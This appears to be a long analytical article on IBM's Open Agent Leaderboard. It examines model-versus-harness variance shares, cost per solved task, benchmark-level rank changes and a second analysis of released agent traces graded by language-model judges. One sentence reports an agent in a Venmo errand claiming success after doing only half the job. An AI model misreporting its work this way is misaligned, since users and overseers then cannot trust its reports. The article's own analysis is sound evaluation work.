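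Exgentic can also run Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line agents from OpenAI and Google, but the leaderboard omits both for reasons unrelated to generality. Including them would have let IBM test whether each company's models do best in that company's own agent.

IBM's figure of 0.5% for the agent's design therefore applies to these five harnesses, two of which share the same loop. It would change if IBM tested a different set, even with the same models and tasks. Adding a harness that crashed on every task would make design look very important, and replacing the five with minor variants of ReAct could make it look irrelevant. A company deciding whether to build a specialised harness, or one with several agents or a long-term memory, can't conclude from the 0.5% that the effort would be wasted.

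## Scores, costs and failures on the leaderboard

The five best configurations in IBM's test differ by 11 points in average success rate and about thirteenfold in cost per task. The table shows the ranking from the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post and adds a last column for cost per task divided by success rate.

| Rank | Harness | Model | Success rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
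| 1 | OpenAI Solo | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | $8.54 | $11.70 |
| 2 | Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | $8.03 | $11.99 |
| 3 | Smolagent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66% | $4.39 | $6.65 |
| 4 | ReAct with shortlisting | Gemini 3 Pro | 62% | $0.66 | $1.06 |
| 5 | ReAct with shortlisting | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | $3.78 | $6.10 |

IBM invited other developers to add their results to the Open Agent Leaderboard. In August 2026, the page still had 150 rows, the same number that IBM's own tests produced, and showed no update since May.

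Four of the top five rows use Claude Opus 4.5, and their success rates range from 62% to 73% depending on the harness. Plain ReAct with the same model is not in the top five, so it scored 62% at most. The spread across these four harnesses and ReAct is therefore at least 11 points.

The two rows with ReAct and shortlisting have the same harness and different models. They tie at 62%, but the Opus version costs almost six times as much. The top five leaves out the weaker models GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which account for 15 of the 25 configurations. That is probably why the harness seems to matter more for success in these rows, and the model more for cost, even though IBM found that the model is the dominant factor.

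The best harness also depends on the model. No other harness gave Gemini 3 Pro a higher average than ReAct with shortlisting, but three harnesses beat it with Opus 4.5. A company that chose OpenAI Solo because it came first, but ran it on Gemini to save money, would get a configuration that scored no higher than 62%.

Some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The launch table gives no margins of error, whereas Terminal-Bench, a leaderboard for agents that use a command line, gives a margin of two to three points for each score. *CORE-Bench Hard*, one of HAL's leaderboards, shows the lowest and highest results when an agent has run more than once.

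If IBM ran all 50 airline tasks and 100 tasks from each of the other five benchmarks, an average success rate of 67% would have a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. Claude Code's one-point lead over Smolagent would then be too small to distinguish from chance, while the 11-point gap between first and fifth place would be hard to attribute to chance. Readers can replace these assumed task counts with the session counts in the results file.

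### What cost per success assumes

On 100 tasks, OpenAI Solo with Opus 4.5 costs $854 and solves 73, or $11.70 per solved task. The Gemini configuration costs $66 and solves 62, or $1.06 per solved task. Claude Code costs slightly less than OpenAI Solo per task attempted but slightly more per solved task, because it solves fewer.

This measure treats a failed task as costing only the price of the run. That may be roughly right for a research question, where the user gets a useless answer and tries something else. It's wrong for an airline agent that cancels the wrong flight, since the airline has to pay for a new ticket and an employee's time.

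It also assumes that someone knows which tasks failed. The benchmark's grader identifies them, but a company would have to check the work itself and couldn't rely on the agent's own report. In the Venmo errand, the agent reported success after doing half the job.

Retrying a particular task until the agent succeeds won't necessarily cost $1.06. If every attempt had an independent 62% chance of success, two attempts would solve about 86% of tasks. But if the agent fails mostly on tasks it can't do, a second attempt would raise the cost and solve few additional tasks.

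If a company hands failed tasks to an employee, which agent is cheaper overall depends on how much each failure costs to fix. OpenAI Solo with Opus solves 11 more tasks per hundred than the Gemini configuration and costs $788 more, or about $72 for each additional task. If an employee can fix a failure for less than $72, the Gemini configuration is cheaper overall. If a fix costs $150, OpenAI Solo is cheaper, with a total of about $4,900 per hundred tasks, including fixes, compared with $5,770 for Gemini.

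IBM's dollar figures cover only part of the total cost, because Exgentic counts the cost of the agent but not of any human checking. The figures also average over different kinds of work. In the runs that Wang analysed, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 used an average of about 4.2 million tokens per AppWorld task, twelve times the 350,000 it used per retail conversation. A shop that used an agent only for customer service could therefore pay much less than $8.03 per task.

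### Where the order changes between benchmarks

Two agents with the same average score can be good at different tasks. IBM's results file gives the official scores, and Wang produced a separate breakdown by having a language model, usually GPT-4.1, judge the released traces. The table uses Wang's figures to compare Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both running in Claude Code.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
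|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 26% (27 runs) | 67% (9 runs) |
| BrowseComp+ | 69% (49 runs) | 55% (77 runs) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% (138 runs) | 87% (30 runs) |
| τ²-bench airline | 65% (34 runs) | 100% (38 runs) |
| τ²-bench retail | 95% (126 runs) | 82% (34 runs) |
| τ²-bench telecom | 82% (39 runs) | 33% (10 runs) |
| Average of the six | 73% | 71% |

Gemini's and Opus's averages are two points apart, but Gemini leads by 35 points on airline tasks and Opus leads by 49 on telecom tasks. From these results, an airline and a phone company would choose different models, and the averages would not help either company decide.

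When two averages are close, their order can depend on which benchmarks are included and how much each one counts. The three parts of τ²-bench make up half of IBM's average. If they counted as one benchmark, with a quarter of the weight, Opus would fall to 69% and Gemini to 70%, putting Gemini ahead. A one-point lead isn't meaningful with so few runs, though.

The best harness can also change between benchmarks. With Kimi K2.5, Wang's judge passed 92% of Smolagent's AppWorld runs and 78% of Claude Code's. On software repair, Claude Code led by 94% to 75%. Smolagent's lead on AppWorld could easily be chance, because those figures come from only 12 and 18 runs respectively.

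These percentages are probably too high overall. Claude Code with Opus averages 73% here but 67% on IBM's leaderboard. The gap is larger for Claude Code with Gemini, which averages 71% here but can't have scored above 62% there, because it isn't in the top five. The judge may be too lenient, or the released runs may contain easier tasks.

The 100% on software repair suggests that the judge is lenient, because some of SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests reject correct repairs, so a perfect official score would be very unlikely. Wang considers the judge most reliable on this benchmark, where it has the code changes and test output, and least reliable on BrowseComp+, where it has no reference answer. The breakdown is therefore better evidence that the order changes than of any particular score.

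### How far the open-weight models trailed

The open-weight models DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 trailed the closed models by 18 to 29 points on average, according to the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post. The post doesn't define the range, which probably covers comparisons between individual open-weight and closed models. It does describe the open-weight models as competitive in specific combinations.

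Both statements can be true because an average over harnesses includes combinations that nobody would choose. In Wang's breakdown of software repair, Kimi K2.5 succeeded in 94% of runs with Claude Code but 29% with plain tool calling (the ReAct harness). A buyer would use Claude Code, where Kimi K2.5 was six points behind Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 96%. A model that does well in one harness and badly in the others gets a low average, even if its best configuration is nearly as good as a closed model's.

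But the software repair results may make the open-weight models look better than they are. Their released runs cover only that benchmark and AppWorld, so they provide no evidence about customer service, which makes up half of IBM's average. A company that wants an open-weight model for customer service can check the official τ²-bench rows for the harness it plans to use.

Among newer models, a lower price can still compensate for a lower success rate. Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* gives each model an improvement score and a median cost per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores +20.35% at $6.17, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from October 2026, scores +5.13% at $0.19. However, the closed GPT-6 Luna scores +2.86% at $0.08, close to the cheap open-weight models on both measures. The gap between open and closed models is therefore partly a gap between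 cheap and expensive ones.

### What failed runs cost

Failed runs cost 20% to 54% more than successful ones in IBM's experiments. If that range applies to each configuration, failures would account for 42% to 49% of spending with the Gemini configuration, which fails on 38% of tasks, and 31% to 36% with OpenAI Solo and Opus, which fails on 27%. The launch post doesn't break the range down by harness or model.

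A run can cost this much more without being much longer, because the model usually receives the whole history again on every turn, so later turns cost more than earlier ones. If the history makes up most of the input and the provider gives no discount for repeated text, the cost grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. A failed run would then need only about 10% more turns to cost 20% more, and about 24% more turns to cost 54% more. The effect would be weaker for plain ReAct on AppWorld, because the tool descriptions take up much of the input and stay the same length.

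Task difficulty probably explains some of the difference. Agents take longer on hard tasks and fail them more often, so even a successful run on a hard task may be expensive. Measuring how much money agents waste after going wrong would require comparing failed and successful runs of the same task.

The limit on the length of a run also affects the figure. Exgentic stops a run after 100 steps by default, which caps the amount an agent stuck in a loop can spend. With a limit of 300, that agent could cost far more when it fails. A limit of 50 would save money on runs that would fail anyway, but it would also cut off some that were about to succeed, especially in software repair.

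An average over all six benchmarks can also hide opposite patterns. Wang found that failed coding runs used more tokens than successful ones, because the agents kept trying things that didn't work, while failed customer-service runs used fewer, because the agents gave up early. On the telecom tasks, for example, OpenAI Solo with GPT-4.1, an older model that isn't on IBM's leaderboard, made about three model calls per run and succeeded in 6% of runs. Smolagent with the same model made about 20 calls and succeeded in 51%.

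A company could therefore use a spending alert to catch a coding agent that is stuck, but the alert would miss a customer-service agent that quits after three turns. That agent would also appear inexpensive in a ranking by cost per task.

### Do general agents match specialised ones?

IBM reports that general agents matched or beat the best specialised systems on most of the six benchmarks. It compared the highest general-agent score on each benchmark with the top score on that benchmark's original leaderboard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, mainly because the top general agent can differ between benchmarks.

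In Wang's figures, Claude Code averages about 86% when each benchmark uses the better of Opus and Gemini, but no more than 73% with either model alone. A buyer who wants one agent for all six jobs can't get the 86%. IBM's comparison can show that each benchmark has a general agent that does well on it, but not that a single agent does well on all of them.

Picking the highest score also favours lucky runs. If five configurations each had a true success rate of 70% on the 50 airline tasks, and their luck was independent, the best would score about 77% on average. The same bias raises the top score on the original leaderboard, so it doesn't necessarily favour the general agents, but it makes a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

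A bigger problem is that the two agents may use different models. If a specialised system entered a leaderboard a year earlier with an older model, a general agent with Opus 4.5 could beat it because of the newer model, even with a worse harness. A company that used the newer model in both agents might still score several points higher with the specialised one.

Test conditions can also differ. A different search engine can change a BrowseComp+ score by more than ten points, and τ²-bench has had several versions of its tasks and grading rules. IBM's agents weren't tuned for specific benchmarks, which would put them at a disadvantage, so their results are more impressive where they matched the top score. But the differences don't all work in the same direction, and the two scores don't show how far they cancel out.

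A fair test would run a general and a specialised harness with the same models on the same tasks, as HAL did in its airline tests. After Liu's correction for ungraded runs, HAL's Generalist matched the harness written for the benchmark, which is better evidence for IBM's claim than IBM's own comparison. In Rodionov's experiments with unfamiliar games, however, the specialised harness still did better when both used the same model. General agents may have caught up with specialised ones on familiar work, such as changing a flight, but not on tasks that are new to the model.

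## How the 27.8% and 0.5% should be read

IBM's 27.8% is the model's share of the differences between results, not its share of performance. If the models had all been equally good on average, the model's variance share would have been zero, even though no agent on the leaderboard could do anything without a model. The percentage therefore depends on which models and harnesses IBM chose to compare.

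### How to calculate a variance share

Suppose two models run in two harnesses and get these success rates, in percent:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Harness's average | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, an experiment with agents on medical tasks, split each score into five parts:

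y = μ + α + β + γ + ε

- y is the score of one run.
- μ is the average of all the scores, here 60.
- α is the model's main effect, the distance between the model's average and μ. It is +10 for model A and −10 for model B.
- β is the harness's main effect, the distance between the harness's average and μ. It is 0 for both harnesses.
- γ is the interaction, which is whatever μ, α and β leave over in a configuration's average. For model A in harness 1 they add up to 70, but the score is 80, so γ is +10.
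- ε is the difference between one run and the average of repeated runs of the same configuration. The example has only one run of each, so it has no ε.

The next step is to square each score's distance from μ and add up the squares. This gives the total sum of squares:

SS(total) = 20² + 0² + (−20)² + 0² = 800

Each factor has its own sum of squares, which counts the factor's effect once for every score:

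SS(model) = 10² + 10² + (−10)² + (−10)² = 400

SS(harness) = 0² + 0² + 0² + 0² = 0

SS(interaction) = 10² + (−10)² + (−10)² + 10² = 400

A factor's variance share is its sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. The model's share is 400/800, or 50%. The harness's share is 0% and the interaction's is 50%. The shares add up to 100% when every model runs in every harness equally often, as in IBM's grid.

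The choice of harness can matter even when the harness share is 0%. Moving from harness 1 to harness 2 lowers model A's success rate by 20 points and raises model B's by 20. The two changes cancel in the harness averages, which are all the main effect measures. A company that uses model A would still lose a quarter of its successes by picking harness 2.

Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the harness share as the harness's main effect plus the interaction, which makes it 50% in the example. In their own experiment, the main effect was 12% and the interaction another 12%, so including the interaction doubled the harness share. IBM's 0.5% is presumably the main effect alone.

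They also compare the two more directly, by holding the model fixed and measuring how much its scores vary between harnesses, then holding the harness fixed and measuring how much the scores vary between models. In the example, the variance is 100 on average when only the harness changes and 200 when only the model changes. The ratio of the first to the second, 0.5, is a better indication of how much the choice of harness matters than the harness's main effect, which is zero. The ratio exceeds 1 only if the harness's main effect is larger than the model's.

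### Why the ratio of 56 overstates the gap

IBM's analysis attributes 27.8% of the variance in results to the model and 0.5% to the harness, a ratio of about 56. Because variance is measured in squared units, the ratio in percentage points is the square root of 56, so the spread due to the model is about 7.5 times the spread due to the harness.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures spread in points. Suppose IBM's results had an overall standard deviation of 20 points. A share of 27.8% would then mean that the models' averages had a standard deviation of about 10.5 points, and a share of 0.5% would mean that the harnesses' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The spread between models would be about 7.5 times the spread between harnesses, even though the models' share of the variance is about 56 times as large.

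The ratio of 56 is also imprecise because the 0.5% is rounded. The unrounded share could be between 0.45% and 0.55%, which would put the ratio between about 50 and 62.

### What the remaining 71.7% could contain

The contents of the remaining 71.7% depend on what IBM counted as one result. It could have been each configuration's average over the six benchmarks, its success rate on each benchmark, or the outcome of each task. Neither the launch post nor the notes on the data makes clear which IBM used.

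If the calculation used each configuration's average score, differences between benchmarks would be averaged out, and the remaining 71.7% would be interaction between model and harness, plus chance. If it used separate benchmark results, the remainder would also include differences in difficulty between benchmarks and in how well each model does on a given benchmark. Examples of the latter are Gemini 3 Pro's lead on airline tasks and Claude Opus 4.5's lead on telecom tasks.

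If the analysis used results from single tasks, most of the unexplained variance would come from the tasks themselves. Each outcome is either 0 or 100, so even a configuration with a steady success rate of 70% has widely spread results. Gringras (2026) saw this in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which analysed 60,112 graded answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. The choice of model explained 1.5% of the variance and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, while 77.6% remained after accounting for the model, the benchmark, the harness and every pairing of the three. The models' overall rates of safe answers still ranged from 67% to 89%, so the 1.5% doesn't mean that they were almost equally safe.

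IBM's published scores suggest that its unit was not the single task. If it were, the models' average success rates would need a standard deviation of roughly 24 to 26 points to account for 27.8% of the variance, assuming an overall success rate between 30% and 70%. Opus 4.5 averages at most 66% over the five harnesses, so at least one of the three closed models would have to average below 20%. That is hard to believe, because Gemini 3 Pro reached 62% in one harness and Wang's language-model judge passed about 81% of GPT-5.2's 52 software-repair runs in Claude Code.

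Configuration averages don't fit well either. They would require the interaction to be about two and a half times as large as the model's main effect and the five harness averages to be almost identical. With 15 configurations, if the interactions were random and the harnesses were equally good on average, harness averages would be that close about once in 2,000 tries.

The percentages were therefore most likely calculated from separate benchmark results, and differences between benchmarks probably make up much of the remaining 71.7%. This is an inference from a handful of scores, and Rodionov, who cites IBM's study, refers to "aggregate performance variation", which could mean configuration averages. If the inference is right, the 71.7% mostly reflects IBM's choice of six very different tests and is weak evidence about models or harnesses.

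### Other ways to calculate the shares

The percentages also depend on which total they are divided by. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a study of agents that do scientific work, attributes to the AI model 45.2% of the variance that its statistical model explains, not of all the variance. If IBM divided by only the 28.3% that its two main effects explain, the AI model's share would be 98% instead of 27.8%.

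The shares also depend on the statistical model used. That study fitted eight versions to its data. The AI model's share rose to between 44% and 46% in the versions that let an agent's abilities matter more in some environments than in others, and the share attributed to individual tasks shrank. The harness and the wordiness of the tool descriptions together accounted for less than 2% in the version that fitted best.

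Another choice is whether to correct for luck. Five identical harnesses would still get slightly different averages, so their raw share of the variance would be a little above zero. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of how test settings change models' rankings on alignment benchmarks, uses raw shares to divide up the total variance. It uses omega-squared, which subtracts the amount expected from luck, to find out which setting matters by itself.

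The correction matters most for small shares based on few results. Five harness labels assigned at random to 90 results would explain 4.5% of the variance on average. IBM's harness share can be lower than that because every harness ran with the same models on the same benchmarks, so differences between models and between benchmarks cancel out. Gringras also found a harness share of 0.5%, but with 60,112 answers it was still 0.5% after the correction and far too large to be due to chance. IBM's 0.5% could be a small real effect or no effect, depending on how many results went into it.

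In Wang's regression on the project's released runs, the harness even adds more than the model once the other factors are known.

### How a weak model changes the shares

Variance shares also depend on which models are in the test. In the next example, both models score 10 points higher in harness 1 than in harness 2:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 |

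The overall average is 60. Each model's average and each harness's average is 5 points away from it, so the model and the harness each have a sum of squares of 100 and a share of 50%.

Adding a weaker model C, which scores 35 in harness 1 and 25 in harness 2, lowers the overall average to 50. The three models' averages are now 15 points above, 5 above and 20 below the overall average, so the model's sum of squares is 2 × (15² + 5² + 20²), or 1,300. The harness averages are still 5 points from the overall average, so the harness's sum of squares is 6 × 5², or 150. The model's share has risen from 50% to about 90%, and the harness's has fallen from 50% to about 10%.

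No harness has changed, and every model still gains 10 points from harness 1, so a company that uses model A has as much reason to care about its harness as before. The second result shows only that someone included a weak model, not that harnesses hardly matter.

On one of the four test sets in Wang and colleagues' experiment, leaving out two models changed whether scores varied more between harnesses or between models. The set has 23 questions about patient histories too long to fit in a model's context window. With all five models, the ratio of variation between harnesses to variation between models was 0.64. With only the three models in the main comparison, it was 1.45.

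### Which configurations IBM's figures cover

The leaderboard grew from 15 configurations to 25 when IBM added two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Rodionov, writing in October 2026, describes the finding as part of IBM's "closed-source comparison". If that is right, the 27.8% and 0.5% don't cover either open-weight model.

An older pair of figures also suggests this. *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post from 3 March, gives 28.2% for the model and 0.6% for the harness, apparently from an earlier version of IBM's study. These figures are second-hand and need checking. If they are correct, the shares barely changed between the two versions, which would be surprising if IBM had added two much weaker models in between.

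The open-weight models trailed by 18 to 29 points on average. A gap of 20 points would alone give the five models' averages a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, so adding the open-weight models would probably have changed the model's share by more than 0.4 points. A small correction to the results for the same 15 configurations seems a more likely explanation.

It's harder to predict what the shares would be for all 25 configurations. The gap between open and closed models would raise the model's share, as in the example with model C. But Kimi K2.5's results on software repair seem to depend heavily on the harness. Large differences between harnesses add to the interaction, and to the harness's main effect if other models show them too. The model's share could therefore fall instead.

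The blog post reads too much into these figures when it concludes that "The model IS the agent" from the finding that the five harnesses did not differ significantly once the model was taken into account. In the example with models A and B at the start, the harness averages are equal, yet each model's score changes by 20 points depending on the harness. The post does limit its conclusion to agents that start each task without memory of earlier ones, which fits how IBM ran its test.

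### How the model can dominate while the harness still matters

In the Open Agent Leaderboard launch post, Bandel writes that "the agent matters" and also that "the model explains most of the results". The second statement is true only in comparison with the harness. The model accounts for 98% of what the two main effects explain together, but its overall share is 27.8%.

Bandel's evidence that the agent matters comes from comparing three harnesses that all ran Opus 4.5. The 0.5% instead comes from averaging each harness over several models, which gives no more weight to Opus than to GPT-5.2, so a harness that is good for Opus can still be mediocre on average.

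The published scores show that something like this must have happened. Opus 4.5's scores in the five harnesses span at least 11 points and have a standard deviation of at least 4 points. If every model gained and lost the same number of points from each harness as Opus does, the harness averages would also have a standard deviation of at least 4 points. For the harness to account for only 0.5% of the variance, the standard deviation of all the results would then have to be about 57 points, which is impossible because percentages between 0 and 100 can't have a standard deviation above 50.

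If the 0.5% is an ordinary main effect from the full grid, the other models can't all respond to harnesses the way Opus does. Either the harness makes less difference to them, or they do better in different harnesses than Opus does. Gemini 3 Pro is an example of the second, since it did no better in OpenAI Solo than in ReAct with shortlisting.

In Gringras's experiment, the harness also explained 0.5% of the variance, yet it changed some models' scores substantially. The experiment compared asking a model directly with using three harnesses. One harness, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate model calls and combines the answers. The separate calls often don't receive the multiple-choice options. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. On TruthfulQA, a test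 of truthfulness, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by up to 47.5 points depending on the harness.

The swings come from multiple-choice safety tests, so their size can't be carried over to software repair or customer service. Part of the effect comes from the missing answer options, a fault that a developer could fix. But a developer who saw only the 0.5% would have had no reason to look for it.

IBM's leaderboard lacks a figure for the share of variance that comes from the interaction between model and harness. Wang and colleagues' ratio shows how much that share matters. It divides the variance between harnesses with the same model by the variance between models in the same harness. If the interaction's share is I%, the ratio is (0.5 + I) / (27.8 + I). The table converts this ratio into points for several values of I.

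| Interaction's share of the variance | Spread between harnesses for every 10 points of spread between models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 points |
| 4% | 3.8 points |
| 10% | 5.3 points |
| 20% | 6.5 points |
| 71.7% | 8.5 points |

Most readers would take the first row's result from the headline, that the harness moves scores about an eighth as much as the model does. That row assumes an interaction of exactly zero, which Opus's results rule out. The second row is roughly right for IBM's test if all its results had a standard deviation of 20 points and the other models' scores varied between harnesses as much as Opus's. The last row assumes that the entire remainder is interaction, which is very unlikely.

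In every row the model matters more than the harness, so Bandel's claim that the model dominates holds whatever the size of the interaction. How much a company can gain by changing harnesses is far less certain. If the interaction were 10%, a modest part of the 71.7%, the choice of harness would change scores about half as much as the choice of model.

The results file has the data needed to replace these guesses with a single figure. An analyst could average each configuration's scores over the six benchmarks, then apply the method from the four-score example to the 25 averages. Repeating this with only the 15 closed-model configurations would show how much DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 change the balance between model and agent design.

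## A second analysis of the project's runs that puts the harness first

In June 2026 Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating AI systems, published Wang's analysis of the project's traces, which reached the opposite conclusion from IBM's. Wang found that the harness explains about seven times as much of the variation in success as the model does. The post also demonstrates Braintrust's product, but the company has no obvious stake in whether the harness or the model matters more.

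Wang analyzed a different set of runs from IBM's, so the result is not a recalculation of IBM's. The 1,781 traces cover only some of the combinations in IBM's grid, and 564 of them, almost a third, use GPT-4.1, which isn't on IBM's leaderboard.

### From ungraded traces to percentages

Exgentic stores scores in separate files from its logs of model calls, and the public release left the scores out. The release does include an error field, but it contains a message even when the number of errors is zero. Wang therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1, grade the runs. For each run, GPT-4.1 received the task, the agent's final conversation with the tool results, and a grading rule for the benchmark. It returned 1 for success or 0 for failure, with a confidence level and a short reason. The prompt included instructions to grade strictly and give 0 to anything ambiguous or unverified. GPT-4o graded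 the runs in which GPT-4.1 was the agent's model, so that no model graded its own runs.

Wang then fitted a regression to the 1,780 runs that had a grade:

P(success) = c + b + m + h

- c is a baseline.
- b is an adjustment for the benchmark.
- m is an adjustment for the model.
- h is an adjustment for the harness.

The baseline for the harness adjustments is the ReAct harness, which is plain tool calling. Claude Code was 28 points above this baseline, Smolagent was 15 above, and ReAct with shortlisting and OpenAI Solo were each 15 below.

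The seven-to-one ratio comes from incremental R². R² is the share of the variance in the grades that the formula accounts for, and a factor's incremental R² is how much R² rises when that factor is added after all the others. Wang's figures are 12.7% for the benchmark, 5.3% for the harness and 0.7% for the model.

In a full grid like IBM's, a factor's incremental R² equals its main effect's share of the variance. In uneven data it can be far smaller. Suppose model A ran only in harness 1 and succeeded 80% of the time, and model B ran only in harness 2 and succeeded 40% of the time. Either factor alone accounts for the whole gap, so adding the other explains nothing more, and both have an incremental R² of zero. An analyst can't tell from such data whether the model or the harness caused the gap.

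The percentages also look smaller than the effects behind them, because they are shares of the variance in single runs, which either succeed or fail. About 64% of the runs passed. At that rate, the model's 0.7% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points and the harness's 5.3% to about 11, so the harness's effect is less than three times the model's. IBM's 27.8% probably comes from success rates on whole benchmarks, so it isn't comparable with Wang's 0.7%.

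### How reliable the grades are

Wang describes the grades as estimates and rates the judge's reliability as medium on AppWorld and τ²-bench, where it can't see the final state of the database. *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of desktop tasks for agents, shows how much seeing the final state can matter. Human annotators graded 120 runs. A program that inspected the final state of the applications agreed with them on 113 runs, and a language-model judge that used the trace and screenshots agreed on 95.

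GPT-4.1 can also be a lenient judge. In *Terminal-World* (2026), it and three other models reviewed 300 command-line runs that had failed an automatic check. GPT-4.1 rated 66% of them as completed, and the other three were within about five percentage points of that. Some of those verdicts may be right, since automatic checks sometimes fail correct work. But if Wang's judge passed a similar share of runs that really did fail, the success rates based on its verdicts would be much too high.

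Errors spread evenly over all runs would mostly shrink every factor's share. Errors that favour one harness are worse. If unverified work scores 0, a harness that leaves more test output in the trace has an advantage even if its work is no better. Wang suspects something similar behind Claude Opus 4.5's 100% score on software repair, because Claude explains each step and confirms its own solution, and the judge may mistake thoroughness for success. All 138 of those runs used Claude Code, so the habit could come from the model, the harness or both.

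Using two judges creates another problem. GPT-4o graded only GPT-4.1's runs, so a difference in strictness between the judges would look like a difference between GPT-4.1 and the other models. If GPT-4o was more lenient, GPT-4.1 would look closer to the newer models, and the share of the results attributed to the model would shrink. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of grading on τ²-bench, cites work by Chou that found only moderate consistency between judges of code quality and concluded that they aren't interchangeable.

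Having both judges grade the same few hundred runs would show how large this problem is. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) removes the agent's closing message, or everything the agent wrote, and has the judge grade the run again, a check that would also suit these traces. The best remedy would be for the project to release the official result for each session, so that anyone could check Wang's grades run by run.

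### Which combinations the traces cover

The next table shows the number of runs for each model and benchmark, with the number of harnesses in brackets. It is based on Wang's main results table, which leaves out combinations of model, harness and benchmark with fewer than ten runs.

| Model | AppWorld | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (2) | 49 (1) | 138 (1) | 34 (1) | 126 (1) | 39 (1) |
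| Gemini 3 Pro | 161 (3) | 77 (1) | 30 (1) | 38 (1) | 34 (1) | 10 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 52 (1) | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 (3) | – | 96 (4) | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53 (3) | – | 63 (2) | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | – | – | – | 122 (3) | 309 (4) | 131 (4) |

Opus and Gemini, the two models in IBM's top five, were tested in more than one harness only on AppWorld. On the table's other benchmarks, they ran only in Claude Code. All the evidence about harnesses comes from GPT-4.1 for customer service and from the two open-weight models for software repair. The table has no harness comparison for BrowseComp+.

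Comparisons between models have a similar gap. GPT-4.1 was run with the same harness and benchmark as another model only in Claude Code on the retail and telecom tasks, which account for 66 of its runs. For its other runs, the regression can estimate how good GPT-4.1 is only by assuming that a harness adds the same number of points everywhere.

Even when two models share a harness and a benchmark, they may have been given different tasks. In retail, for example, Opus scored 95% and Gemini 82%, but Wang warns that Opus may have had easier tasks. The regression adjusts for the benchmark but not for the task.

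### The main example compares two benchmarks

Wang's first example of the harness's importance mixes results from two different benchmarks. Wang reports that Claude scored 100% on SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, in Claude Code and 14% in plain tool calling. According to the tables in the same post, all 138 of Claude's SWE-bench runs used Claude Code. Its 83 tool-calling runs, which had the 14% success rate, were all in AppWorld, where the tasks are app errands.

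On AppWorld alone, Claude succeeded in 26% of 27 runs with Claude Code and 14% of 83 runs with tool calling. With so few runs, a gap this size could easily be due to chance. One of Wang's charts shows this comparison, with a gap of 11 points.

Wang makes a second, similar mistake in writing that GPT-4.1 failed 53% to 90% of the time on SWE-bench and AppWorld. The traces contain GPT-4.1 runs only on τ²-bench. Neither mistake affects the regression, which Wang ran on the individual rows.

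### Comparisons within one model and one benchmark

The cleanest evidence in the traces is the set of cases where the same model ran on the same benchmark in more than one harness. There are nine of these in Wang's main table, with the number of runs in brackets:

| Model and benchmark | Claude Code | Smolagent | ReAct | ReAct with shortlisting | OpenAI Solo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, AppWorld | 78% (18) | 92% (12) | 12% (17) | – | – |
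| Kimi K2.5, SWE-bench Verified | 94% (35) | 75% (28) | 29% (21) | – | 33% (12) |
| DeepSeek V3.2, AppWorld | 80% (25) | – | 36% (11) | 18% (17) | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2, SWE-bench Verified | 96% (26) | 81% (37) | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5, AppWorld | 26% (27) | – | 14% (83) | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AppWorld | – | – | 16% (77) | 9% (64) | 10% (20) |
| GPT-4.1, airline | – | 40% (47) | 47% (59) | – | 12% (16) |
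| GPT-4.1, retail | 93% (44) | 90% (104) | 90% (127) | – | 65% (34) |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 18% (22) | 51% (68) | 46% (24) | – | 6% (17) |

In six of the nine rows, the best and worst harnesses are more than 25 points apart. The largest gap is Kimi K2.5's on AppWorld, where it succeeded in 11 of 12 runs (92%) with Smolagent and 2 of 17 (12%) with ReAct. There were few runs, but the gap is too large to be luck alone. The 95% confidence intervals, 65% to 99% for Smolagent and 3% to 34% for ReAct, don't overlap.

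Easier tasks or a judge biased toward one harness's traces could still explain part of such a gap, but they are very unlikely to explain 80 points. Kimi K2.5 also did poorly in ReAct on software repair, where the judge has the code changes and test results. Together, these results are good evidence that the harness can matter a great deal for a particular model and job.

It is much weaker evidence for a general ranking of harnesses. Claude Code's 28-point advantage over ReAct is an average of very different results. The advantage is 65 points for Kimi K2.5 on software repair, but for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, Claude Code is 28 points worse than ReAct. A company that switched its GPT-4.1 phone-support agent from ReAct to Claude Code because of the average could lose more than half its successes.

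Wang adds that changing the harness is nearly free because it barely affects how many tokens an agent uses. The results table doesn't support this. On AppWorld, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 2.25 million tokens per run in Claude Code and 0.21 million in ReAct with shortlisting. On software repair, Kimi K2.5 used about eight times as many tokens in Smolagent as in OpenAI Solo.

### Why the model's share is so small

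Models also differ widely in these runs when the harness is the same. In Claude Code, Opus succeeded on 82% of telecom tasks and GPT-4.1 on 18%. On AppWorld, also in Claude Code, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 80% and Opus 26%.

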